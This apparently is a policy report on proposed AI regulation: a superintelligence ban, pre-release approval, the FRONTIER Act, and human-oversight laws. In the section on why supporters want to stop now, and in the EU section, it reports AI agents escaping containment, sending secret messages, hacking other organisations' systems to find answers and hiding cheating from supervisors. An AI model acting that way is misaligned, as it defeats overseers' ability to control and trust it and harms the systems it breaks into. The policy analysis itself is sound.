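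The threat test is the hardest to apply, because nobody can safely test whether a model could disempower humanity. Regulators would have to infer this from related abilities, such as whether the model can hack, persuade people and copy itself to other computers. The summary's reference to "undermining" the government broadens the test, perhaps enough to include a model that could run an effective disinformation campaign.

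The bill lists some signs that are easier to observe, which it calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". They include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. Roll Call describes systems with these characteristics as banned, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign. This could matter more than the main definition for models already in use. A ban on any model able to deceive people would cover systems that exist today, since OpenAI's own agents tried to hide their cheating from their supervisors during a safety exercise.

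Hawley's bill shows one way to narrow the definition. According to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, the bill is concerned with systems that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human cognition across most domains, and potentially modify themselves to escape human control. Requiring autonomy as well as skill would exempt a chatbot that gives expert answers only when asked, but a company could then come closer to an uncontrollable system before the law stopped it.

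A definition based on performance is not enough by itself, because nobody can measure a model's performance before it exists. A company might learn that it had broken the ban only after training the model. To prevent superintelligence rather than only punish those who build it, the government would have to rely on the computation threshold and the bill's requirement that companies submit their plans before development begins.

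### Why supporters want to stop now

The sponsors' main evidence is a series of incidents in the summer of 2026. Sanders's office described in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* how more than 1,000 OpenAI agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, found a way onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Axios reported that the agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to find answers for an assignment. According to MeriTalk, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and Meta disclosed one.

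None of these systems was a superintelligence, and Meta blamed a mistake in setting up a test, so the companies may simply need better security. Supporters reply that a company that fails to contain its current agents should not build more capable ones. That is a good argument for a pause but a weaker one for a permanent ban, because containment methods may improve.

Supporters also point out that the companies once promised to stop. In 2023 Anthropic said it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its models outpaced its safeguards, and in 2025 OpenAI and Meta made similar commitments. Sanders's office says none of them has taken meaningful steps to honour these promises. Common Dreams reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has conceded that "we have needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security". A company that stops alone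 loses customers and staff to its rivals. Perhaps the best reason to prefer a law to voluntary promises is that it would prevent much of this loss by stopping all American laboratories together.

Some people in the industry agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill, saying superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, told Cappelletti's news agency that existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

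Politicians in both parties fear losing control of AI, but far fewer support a ban at any level of ability. In September Sanders attended a conference on AI legislation alongside Republicans including Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, though attending does not imply support for his bill. Hawley's bill, which has one Democratic and one Republican cosponsor, concentrates on evaluating risks. On the day Sanders and Casar announced their plan, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would give organisations voluntary guidelines for using AI agents.

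### Objections to acting alone and acting for ever

Even sympathetic groups have reservations. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the Alliance for Secure AI, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach". He has called for an enforceable deal between the United States and China. Others, including some in the technology industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. President Trump rejects restraint altogether and told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

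Casar answered that no other industry sets its own rules according to its own tolerance for risk. That is a fair criticism of self-regulation, but it does not address foreign competition. Sanders came closer to addressing it when he recalled that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. But Reagan did not halt American weapons programmes before he signed, whereas this bill would halt American AI development before negotiations began. Its supporters could reply that the country can safely stop first if, as Trump says, it leads China "by a lot", though the strength of that reply depends on how long the pause lasts.

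Because a permanent ban forbids a level of performance, it would apply even to a system that researchers had shown to be safe and that could speed up medical research. The best reply is that a later Congress can lift a mistaken ban, and specialised medical models remain legal in the meantime, whereas there may be no way to reverse the mistake if a company builds something it cannot control. This reply works only if the risk is real. Axios noted that some critics regard talk of an AI apocalypse as another form of hype for the industry and would rather deal with the harm AI does to people now.

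### The December speech and the polls

Sanders made his fullest case on the Senate floor on 2 December, when he declared AI a national emergency. The declaration had no legal effect because only the president can formally declare an emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders conceded that the experts' fears might prove "misplaced" but said he "would rather be safe than sorry".

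Sanders relied heavily on experts' warnings. *Bernie Sanders to declare AI a national emergency* (Curi, 2026) lists among these experts the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and industry leaders such as Amodei, Elon Musk and Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer. Not all of their warnings support his bill. Wang had written that it was hard to imagine humans keeping control of an AI "1000x smarter" than they are, but the bill would ban AI long before it reached that point.

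Sanders also cited recent failures in banking, air travel and a National Security Agency communications system as possible early signs of an infrastructure breakdown. The administration said they were not major coordinated cyberattacks, so they are weak evidence for a pause. Sanders compared AI to an unsafe toy or a restaurant that makes its customers ill, which the authorities would investigate or close. In both examples the authorities act after someone is harmed, while under his bill they would act beforehand, as drug regulators do.

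Sanders called the November votes against data centres "an unmistakable message" to Congress, though they were about local construction. Giella cited two polls alongside the speech. Gallup's was also about local construction, with 70% opposed to data centres in their own areas. Politico's was closer to Sanders's argument. It found that about two in three Americans saw at least a "moderate" risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity.

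Neither question was about a pause or a ban. Someone who sees a moderate risk might want a permanent ban, a pause until rules exist, or only stricter testing. To get useful answers, pollsters would need to ask about the ban and the pause separately, since a person could easily support one and not the other. They would also need to specify whether China would stop too, and whether "superintelligence" meant AI as capable as people or far beyond them.

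The bill had not moved since it went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September. Sanders plans to reintroduce it in January, and Abdul El-Sayed, the Democrat who won Michigan's Senate seat in November, has backed similar proposals. Sanders is due to chair the Senate's health, education and labour committee, where he can hold hearings on AI's effect on jobs. But a new version of the bill would probably go back to the Commerce Committee, which he will not chair.

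## Approval before release and a federal regulator

Approval before release means that a company may not release a model until a public authority has reviewed and approved it. Both of Sanders's bills rely on a regulator that does not yet exist, either to approve AI products or to charter the developers of advanced models.

Several milder rules look similar. Suppose a laboratory discovers that its new model can help a novice make a dangerous virus:

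- Under a disclosure duty, such as California's SB 53, the company publishes its assessment of the risk and may release the model anyway.
- Under voluntary testing, government scientists examine the model if the company agrees, and the company decides what to do about the results.
- Under a third-party audit, an outside firm checks the model or the company's safety procedures. A bad report stops nothing unless the law attaches a consequence to it.
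- Under liability, the company may release the model but may have to pay compensation if someone uses it to cause harm.
- Under approval before release, the model stays off the market until the authority says yes.

If the authority does nothing, a model stays off the market under an approval requirement but can be released under the other four rules. A power to block releases falls in between, because the authority can stop a model but has to act in time. Timing matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because no later order can recall the copies people have downloaded.

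### Five proposals compared

Khanna called for a regulator in the Stanford speech that Fox News published, while Senator Markey's office included a much narrower check in its agenda. In June 2026, Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed testing AI models much as regulators test aircraft, and Anthropic (2026) published a detailed framework to accompany it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published eight days before the essay, gives the main role to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that tests models with companies' consent.

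The fifth proposal comes from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They released a 269-page discussion draft on 4 June, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill based on that draft, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the U.S. House of Representatives, with Trahan as a cosponsor.

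| Proposal | Who decides | Test | If a model fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khanna's agency | Third-party verifiers and a new federal agency | Whether the model could cause "serious societal harm" | Not specified |
| Markey's AI Civil Rights Act | The developer or user, after an independent audit | Whether an algorithm discriminates in decisions about jobs, education or health care | No one may deploy it |
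| Anthropic's framework | A federal agency, relying on independent evaluations | Significant risk of catastrophe from biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control or automated AI research | Fines, a bar on further releases or limits on models already in use |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer, after a CAISI evaluation | Capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk | The developer publishes the findings and its response, and may still release |
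| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce, with reports from licensed verifiers | Whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk; an emergency order requires an "imminent" one | The Secretary may suspend development, release or internal use |

Only Khanna's proposal implies full approval for frontier models, and he has not worked out the details. The two industries he cites are also regulated at different stages. The owner of a nuclear reactor needs a permit before building it, so an equivalent AI rule would require approval before training. An aircraft manufacturer can build and test-fly a prototype but needs a certificate before the aircraft carries passengers, so an equivalent AI rule would require approval before release.

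Anthropic's framework is weaker than the aviation comparison suggests. It sets no waiting period before release, so a company could release a model unless the agency intervened. Under one option, the agency also could not intervene just because its own scientists considered a model dangerous. It could do so only if reports were missing, the evaluator was unqualified or lacked access, or the company's or evaluator's assessment found a significant danger. Anthropic offers this option to protect against political abuse.

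OpenAI would make the evaluation compulsory but leave the release decision to the company. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model without penalty. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a critique with the same title from the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) pointed out that the rule would therefore constrain companies least when the agency was busiest.

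The FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months. This requirement would cover companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident, such as an AI-assisted weapons attack, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A verifier that found such a risk to be imminent would have 72 hours to alert the Secretary. A provisional order could last 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Anyone who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

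Weighing benefits against catastrophic risk will be hard. Drug regulators do something similar, but for a particular disease and group of patients, while a frontier model has many uses. Suppose a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and might cause a $1 trillion disaster. If the chance of disaster is 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes, but at 3% the expected loss is $30 billion and it fails. Nobody can yet estimate such probabilities that precisely, so two competent verifiers could easily reach opposite conclusions.

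### State laws and progress in Congress

The proposals also differ on whether federal rules should override state laws. OpenAI wants Congress to override state rules on frontier safety once a federal system is in place. Anthropic would accept this only if the federal rules were at least as strict as the strongest measures in its framework. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), but the FRONTIER Act sets no end date for its override. It would block new state duties on developers at once, while giving large developers up to a year to publish their safety frameworks. Khan warned of this kind of gap, in which state law no longer applies and the federal system does not yet work.

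Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that 11 AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) found that states had passed only modest laws that mirror industry practice, while the strictest bills had failed.

### The executive order and the action against Anthropic

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. The Al Habtoor Research Centre noted that the order states it creates no licensing requirement. According to Just Security, a compulsory system would have needed legal authority that the order did not invoke.

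Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Claude Mythos 5. Such a ban can force a full withdrawal because an online service cannot easily check every customer's nationality.

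OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to organisations the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI did so under pressure from the administration and said the process should not become "the long-term default". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that a nominally voluntary programme had become an involuntary approval system.

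This system had no published test. The administration reportedly completed its "voluntary framework" in early August but did not make it public, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In early November it was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

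The episode shows both that a government can stop a release within days and how it might abuse that power. The James Madison Institute warned that an administration that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions from it, including limits on speech. A commentary in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubted that the model itself had caused much alarm, because the administration had been feuding with Anthropic for almost a year over military uses of Claude.

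The FRONTIER Act would limit this kind of action. Federal officials could restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's emergency orders, and the Secretary would have to notify Congress within three days. But officials could still cite ordinary export-control reasons and argue that the limit did not apply. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one followed, except on constitutional grounds. A suspension like the one that made Anthropic's models unavailable for 19 days could therefore begin and end before any judge considered whether the danger was real.

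### The European Union's powers

The EU also regulates models mainly after release. Under its AI Act, a company can launch a general-purpose model without prior approval. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026). The Commission judges providers on whether they have met their duties under the Act, which for the most capable models include assessing and reducing serious risks.

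The Commission may soon use these powers. Reuters (December 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both companies disclosed that agents had broken out of tests and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, The Next Web, October 2026). If they are right, the Commission can take a model off the market but has little control over what a company does with it before launch.

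### What a 90-day review would delay

Suppose a laboratory finishes a new model every 180 days and must wait for a 90-day review before each release. Customers receive each model 90 days late but still receive one every 180 days, so public AI improves at the same pace as before. A worker whose employer plans to automate gets a one-time delay of 90 days.

Requiring approval before release would not have to change work inside the laboratory. Engineers can use a new model from the first day to write code and run experiments for the next one, which is half finished by the time customers get its predecessor. Delayed sales might leave the company with less money for chips, but investors could cover a three-month gap.

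If the rule also covered internal use, engineers would have to wait 90 days before using a new model in their work. If they could not start the next model without it, each model would take 270 days instead of 180, and progress would slow by a third. The real effect would be smaller because they could keep working with the older model.

Delays would grow if the agency could not keep up with submissions. Khan counts roughly five frontier laboratories. If each submitted two models a year, the agency would receive ten. A single team that spent 90 days on each model could review only four a year, so the backlog would grow by six models annually.

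The 2026 executive order concerns access to models before public release, and the compulsory evaluation in OpenAI's blueprint also applies before release. OpenAI also proposes periodic outside assessments of internal use, but nobody could stop that use on the basis of the assessments. The FRONTIER Act goes further because its verifiers and emergency orders would cover models that a company uses only internally.

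### Whether regulators can keep up

Critics who say regulators will fall behind can cite Amodei's estimate that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to pass through American or European regulation, a delay he wants reforms to shorten. He also says that AI models could hardly program four years ago and now write most of the software at the leading laboratories. At that pace, a model that waited as long as a drug would be obsolete by the time it was released.

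But clinical trials take up most of those years, because researchers have to wait to see how patients respond. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) usually reviews a completed application within about a year. AI evaluators can work faster still, since they run their tests on computers, and Khan considers the computation comparatively cheap.

Expert staff are harder to find. Khan estimated that the Obernolte and Trahan draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, which would have to compete with the laboratories' salaries. The FDA once had a similar shortage. In 1992 Congress let it charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, and review times roughly halved over the following decade. An AI regulator could charge laboratories similar fees, though it would then depend on their money.

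The history of drug regulation also shows a risk in OpenAI's rule for missed deadlines. Until 1962, a company could sell a new drug in the United States if the FDA did not object within a set period, initially 60 days. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, kept thalidomide off the market by repeatedly asking for more data, because each request restarted the review period. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries, and Congress then required companies to get FDA approval before selling any new drug. Khan suggests a compromise for AI, in which a missed deadline leads to a time-limited extension instead of automatic release.

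### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it regulates, can occur without bribery. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lacked the staff to check every part of a new aircraft, so it let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. The aircraft's flight-control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Congressional investigators blamed both Boeing and poor FAA oversight.

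An AI regulator would face the same pressure because most of the experts work for the laboratories. Khan warns that companies could shape the rules by helping to write the tests, since whoever defines a benchmark defines what counts as dangerous. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would choose their own verifiers and could look for lenient ones. The bill would also protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct. The Commerce Department could revoke a bad verifier's licence, but perhaps only after something had gone wrong.

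These problems have partial remedies. Anthropic suggests that agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers. Khan thinks the government could evaluate the models itself because there are so few laboratories. The history of nuclear power supports a separate agency like the one Khanna wants. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated the industry until Congress divided those jobs in 1974. CAISI has a similar conflict of interest because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which exists partly to promote American business.

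After the FAA grounded the 737 MAX, Boeing could not return it to service in the United States until the agency approved the repairs. The case therefore does not show that aviation would be safer without a regulator. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would have no power to keep a model out of use until it approved the fixes.

### The cost to smaller firms

Licensing can also become a "competitive moat that protects incumbents", according to AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*. For example, NuScale, a developer of small nuclear reactors, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of labour preparing its design for certification. It applied at the end of 2016, and the regulator completed the certification in January 2023.

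The evidence from medicine is more mixed. Small biotechnology firms invent many new drugs but often sell them to larger companies before the expensive final trials. Under an approval rule for AI, small laboratories could similarly remain free to invent new methods but depend on a large partner to release them.

Supporters of regulation answer that small firms would be exempt. Anthropic's framework applies only to developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. For a company spending $1 billion, a $20 million review would add 2% to that spending. A start-up that built a product on another company's model would pay nothing. Khan objects that a start-up would face the cost just as it tries to join the frontier, like a "tollbooth". The effect on start-ups therefore depends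 heavily on where Congress sets the threshold and who pays for the review.

Exemptions can also cover dangerous companies. The size tiers in the FRONTIER Act include only companies with both high revenue and high spending. A laboratory that had raised and spent $10 billion but sold nothing would not have to publish a safety framework or hire auditors or verifiers, even if it used a very capable model internally. The Secretary could still issue an emergency order against it, but might learn of the danger only after the laboratory reported an incident.

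## Rules that keep a human in the loop

Human-in-the-loop rules, the first of Khanna's principles, apply after a model is released, when employers use it. In an interview with the Bucks County Beacon, he said a person should decide before anyone goes to jail, a patient gets a prescription or an army launches a missile. He also wants to keep drivers in self-driving trucks to handle bad weather and difficult cases.

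### Three reasons to require a person

The human serves a different purpose in each of Khanna's examples. A doctor reviews a prescription mainly to catch errors. A judge signs a prison sentence so that someone is accountable for it and can explain it on appeal. A driver in a self-driving truck may catch some errors too, but requiring a driver also preserves a job.

These purposes conflict once the machine becomes better than the person. Suppose a prescribing system makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, and doctors' corrections usually make its prescriptions worse. Anyone who wanted human review only to catch errors should now drop it. Someone who wanted an answerable person would keep it, because a computer can't lose a medical licence. Someone who wanted to save doctors' jobs would fight harder for it, since hospitals now have more reason to cut those jobs.

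A single bill requiring human oversight can attract people with different aims. Delegate Cliff Hayes, who sponsored a 2025 Virginia law on AI in criminal justice, wanted to prevent "over-reliance" on biased and opaque tools, according to WVTF's *State legislators wrestled with AI this session* (2025). The national association of court reporters also lobbied the governor's office about the law, according to The JCR's *New Virginia law requiring human oversight for AI in judicial processes* (2025). Its members transcribe hearings, so they have an obvious interest in keeping people in courtrooms.

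### Four types of law

Mishal Khan studies technology and labour policy at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* (2026), she divides American laws and bills into four types.

| Type | What it requires | Example | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple review | A person takes some part in the decision | Virginia HB 1642, on criminal justice | In force since July 2025 |
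| Worker in command | The worker may reject, change or override the AI's output | California AB 2575, on patient care | Vetoed on 30 September 2026 |
| Weightier human evaluation | A person must find support for the AI's conclusion | California SB 947, on discipline and dismissal | Signed on 30 September 2026, in force from July 2027 |
| Protected tasks | AI may not do certain work in a person's place | California AB 1979, on work that requires a clinical licence | Signed on 30 September 2026 |

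The Code of Virginia's *Section 19.2-11.14* (2025) covers decisions from pre-trial detention to parole. The responsible official must make each decision, and none may go ahead "without the involvement of a human decision-maker". The law does not define involvement, so a judge who glances at a defendant's risk score and follows it has probably complied. The defendant may challenge the score, but that helps only if the defence lawyer understands the tool well enough to object. Mishal Khan found versions of some bills that require even less, in which any human review, however brief, exempts a business from disclosing that it used AI.

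The vetoed California bill would have given health workers much more power. Suppose hospital software rates a patient as low risk, but a nurse sees that he is pale and confused and calls the emergency team. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), would have stopped the hospital from punishing her solely for overriding the software, even if its protocol told staff to defer to the software. She would still have had to meet the normal standard of care.

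Governor Gavin Newsom objected that the state's Labor Commissioner would end up deciding clinical questions, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). The legislature had tried to prevent this by stating that the Commissioner need not rule on whether a worker had met the standard of care. But Newsom had a point, because when a hospital says it punished a nurse for bad care and the nurse says it was for overriding the software, the Commissioner would find it hard to tell who is right without judging the care.

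Hospitals and the state's main doctors' association also opposed the bill, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2575*. The California Hospital Association (2026) told senators that health professionals already "retain full oversight". If so, the bill would have changed patient care little but exposed hospitals to more complaints and lawsuits.

SB 947 is the clearest case of a strong rule that became weaker on its way to enactment. Newsom vetoed a broader bill in October 2025 because he considered it too broad, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025). Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote that bill, tried again with SB 947. Early in 2026 his office said the new bill required "independent verification" of an AI system's output (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *CA Senate Approves No Robo Bosses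 Act of 2026*). By the final vote it required only "verification" (Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026*).

Mishal Khan described a version of SB 947 that covered hiring and promotion and made reviewers gather their own evidence. The version Newsom signed covers only discipline and dismissal. An employer that relies primarily on an automated system must have a person corroborate the decision, but that person may use the same data the system used, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

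Suppose warehouse software recommends firing a packer because she scans too few parcels. Her manager can check the scanning records, confirm that the number is low and dismiss her without asking whether her conveyor belt kept breaking down. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) describes a similar problem faced by Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for a health company. The company's software scores her empathy, and she has struggled with the scoring because her voice is hoarse. A manager would have to listen to her calls, not just reread the scores, to notice the hoarseness.

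The law still gives workers some protection. If a worker shows that an employer used an automated system for a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove that it followed the rules or did not rely primarily on the system. An employer must also tell dismissed workers when it relied primarily on such a system and, on request, describe which of the workers' data the system used. The fine is only $500 per violation, which is little for a large company, though courts can also award punitive damages. The California Chamber of Commerce nevertheless opposed the bill because of compliance costs and penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

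AB 1979 became Chapter 854 of California's 2026 laws, according to CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026). It bars AI from "independently" performing work that requires a clinical licence. If a system writes a patient assessment and a nurse signs it after a quick look, the hospital can argue that the system did not act independently, reducing the protected task to a review. An Illinois bill that Mishal Khan cites is more specific, listing nursing assessments, care plans, triage and discharge decisions as work that AI may not do.

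In 2024, California required licensed professionals to decide whether treatment is medically necessary, according to BenefitsPRO's *California governor vetoes PBM bill and private equity deal review bill* (2024). Since September 2026, the state has also prohibited lawyers from "fully handing over core legal work", according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Brookings found that California law also defines community college faculty as human.

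### The European version

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that build "high-risk" AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also includes a warning about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. A separate article requires employers to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

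The strictest rule concerns systems that identify people from a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a list of suspects. Two qualified people must each confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for police and border authorities.

Under the European approach, a court would have to give the Virginia judge the training and authority to question a risk score, which would make it harder for him to follow the score without thinking. But Article 14 does not generally require a person to review every decision, and it does nothing to preserve jobs. An employer could dismiss nine of ten recruiters and train the tenth to oversee the software. The rules were due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring.

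### Whether reviewers catch errors

Human review improves an AI system's decisions only if reviewers correct more mistakes than they introduce. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions, of which 200 are wrong. Reviewers correct half the errors, or 100, but also wrongly change 1% of the 9,800 correct decisions, or 98, so the review reduces the total by only two. If a better system makes only 50 errors and the reviewers perform as before, they correct 25 and add about 100, which raises the total from 50 to about 125.

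Real experiments show a similar pattern. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two, a fairly small gap. Working together usually helped where people were better than the AI and hurt where the AI was better. The experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023. AI has since overtaken people at many more tasks, so if the pattern still holds, a human reviewer now makes the result worse in more cases.

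More recently, Qazi and colleagues (2025) studied over-reliance in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*. They tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a course in using AI critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73%, against 85% for those who received sound advice. The sample is small, but the result suggests that training may not be enough to prevent over-reliance.

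In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between equally qualified job applicants of different races. Without AI advice, participants chose white and non-white applicants about equally often. When a simulated AI system strongly favoured one race, they followed its recommendations in up to 90% of cases. A law requiring a human to make the final choice would have done almost nothing to protect applicants from the system's bias.

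Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and a chatbot set to answer some correctly and others wrongly. Compared with people who had no chatbot, participants were about 25 percentage points more accurate when the chatbot was right and about 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done reduced their tendency to follow bad advice but didn't eliminate it.

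These rules also depend on people being skilled enough to back up the AI, and people who rely on it every day may lose that skill. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the clinics adopted it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared different patients at different times, so the AI may not be the only cause of the drop.

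Laboratory studies may exaggerate the problem because volunteers aren't risking their jobs or a patient's life. They may also understate it, because researchers have to plant many errors to get results, while a reviewer at work may see a hundred correct outputs for every wrong one and stop checking.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found in *To Trust or to Think* that people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to think for themselves first, for example by answering before they saw the AI's suggestion, but they liked working this way less. Employers would have to pay for the extra time, so few would adopt the practice unless a law or union contract required it.

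### Who takes the blame

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on government algorithms, examined 41 policies and argued that people cannot do the checking these policies expect. He also argued that having a person nominally in charge makes agencies feel free to use tools they should have rejected. He proposed that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all, then show evidence that people can oversee it, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

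The reviewer may also take the blame when the system fails. Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argued that a person working with an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for its failures and protect the company that built it.

In 2018, an Uber test car driving itself at night in Arizona struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber's poor safety practices, and the car's software had not been designed to account for pedestrians outside crossings. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was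 at fault, but Uber had asked her to watch a machine that almost never needed intervention, which is a task people do badly.

Supporters of stronger rules accept much of this criticism and want to change the reviewer's situation. National Nurses United, the union that campaigned for AB 2575, said the bill would prevent companies from "scapegoat[ing]" health workers. The bill's liability clause would have stopped a developer or hospital from escaping responsibility by arguing that a worker's failure to override the AI was the real cause of the harm, though a jury could still have found the worker partly at fault.

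Newsom did not discuss this clause in his veto message, as Nonalgorithmic noted. He signed AB 1979 the same day, so California now requires hospitals to take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgement. But clinicians lack the protections that would have made it safer to disagree with a system their employer bought.

Supporters also want laws to specify what a proper review involves. An analysis published by the California Legislature describes a version of SB 1011, a bill on gas and electricity networks, that would require reviewers to have relevant expertise, enough time and information, and authority to reject an AI system's recommendation without being punished. Mishal Khan reports that legislators later removed a ban on systems and performance targets that push workers to agree with the AI. That was a serious loss, because a reviewer with a quota of 200 cases a day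 has little real authority.

These replies answer some of the criticism. Time and authority should help a reviewer who suspects an error but is afraid to act. They will help less if the reviewer never notices the error, as happened with many of the doctors in the Pakistani experiment. Protected tasks avoid this problem because a person does the work instead of checking it, but customers then pay for all of that person's time and are exposed to human mistakes.

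### A driver in every self-driving truck

In *AI for the People*, Khanna (2026) counted 3.6 million truck drivers whose jobs his rule would protect. But only about 2.2 million Americans drive heavy trucks, and many work on local routes that companies will find harder to automate than motorways.

Khanna has not been consistent about how long the rule should last. In December 2025 he supported a transition of roughly five years, during which drivers would move into supervision and logistics, according to TBPN Digest's *Congressman Ro Khanna on AI job displacement, Epstein transparency* (2025). Neither his Stanford speech nor his April essay mentions an end date. In the December interview he also put commercial drivers at about 10% of the workforce, but even 3.6 million drivers are only a little over 2%. Losing those jobs quickly would still be a severe shock to many towns.

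Sanders wrote in *Artificial intelligence is coming for the working class. We must fight back* that 18-wheelers were travelling on Texas highways with nobody at the wheel. Aurora, one of the companies involved, began driverless deliveries between Dallas and Houston in 2025 but put an observer back in the cab within weeks at the truck manufacturer's request.

Khanna argues that trucks should keep their drivers just as aircraft keep their pilots. Autopilot handles most of a typical flight, yet American airlines must have two pilots on board. The rule also covers large cargo airlines, so it does not exist only to protect passengers.

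A truck in trouble can usually slow down and stop, while an aircraft has to land. Labor costs also differ greatly. If two pilots cost an airline $750 an hour and carry 150 passengers, that is $5 per passenger per hour. A truck driver's pay is nearly half the cost of moving the load.

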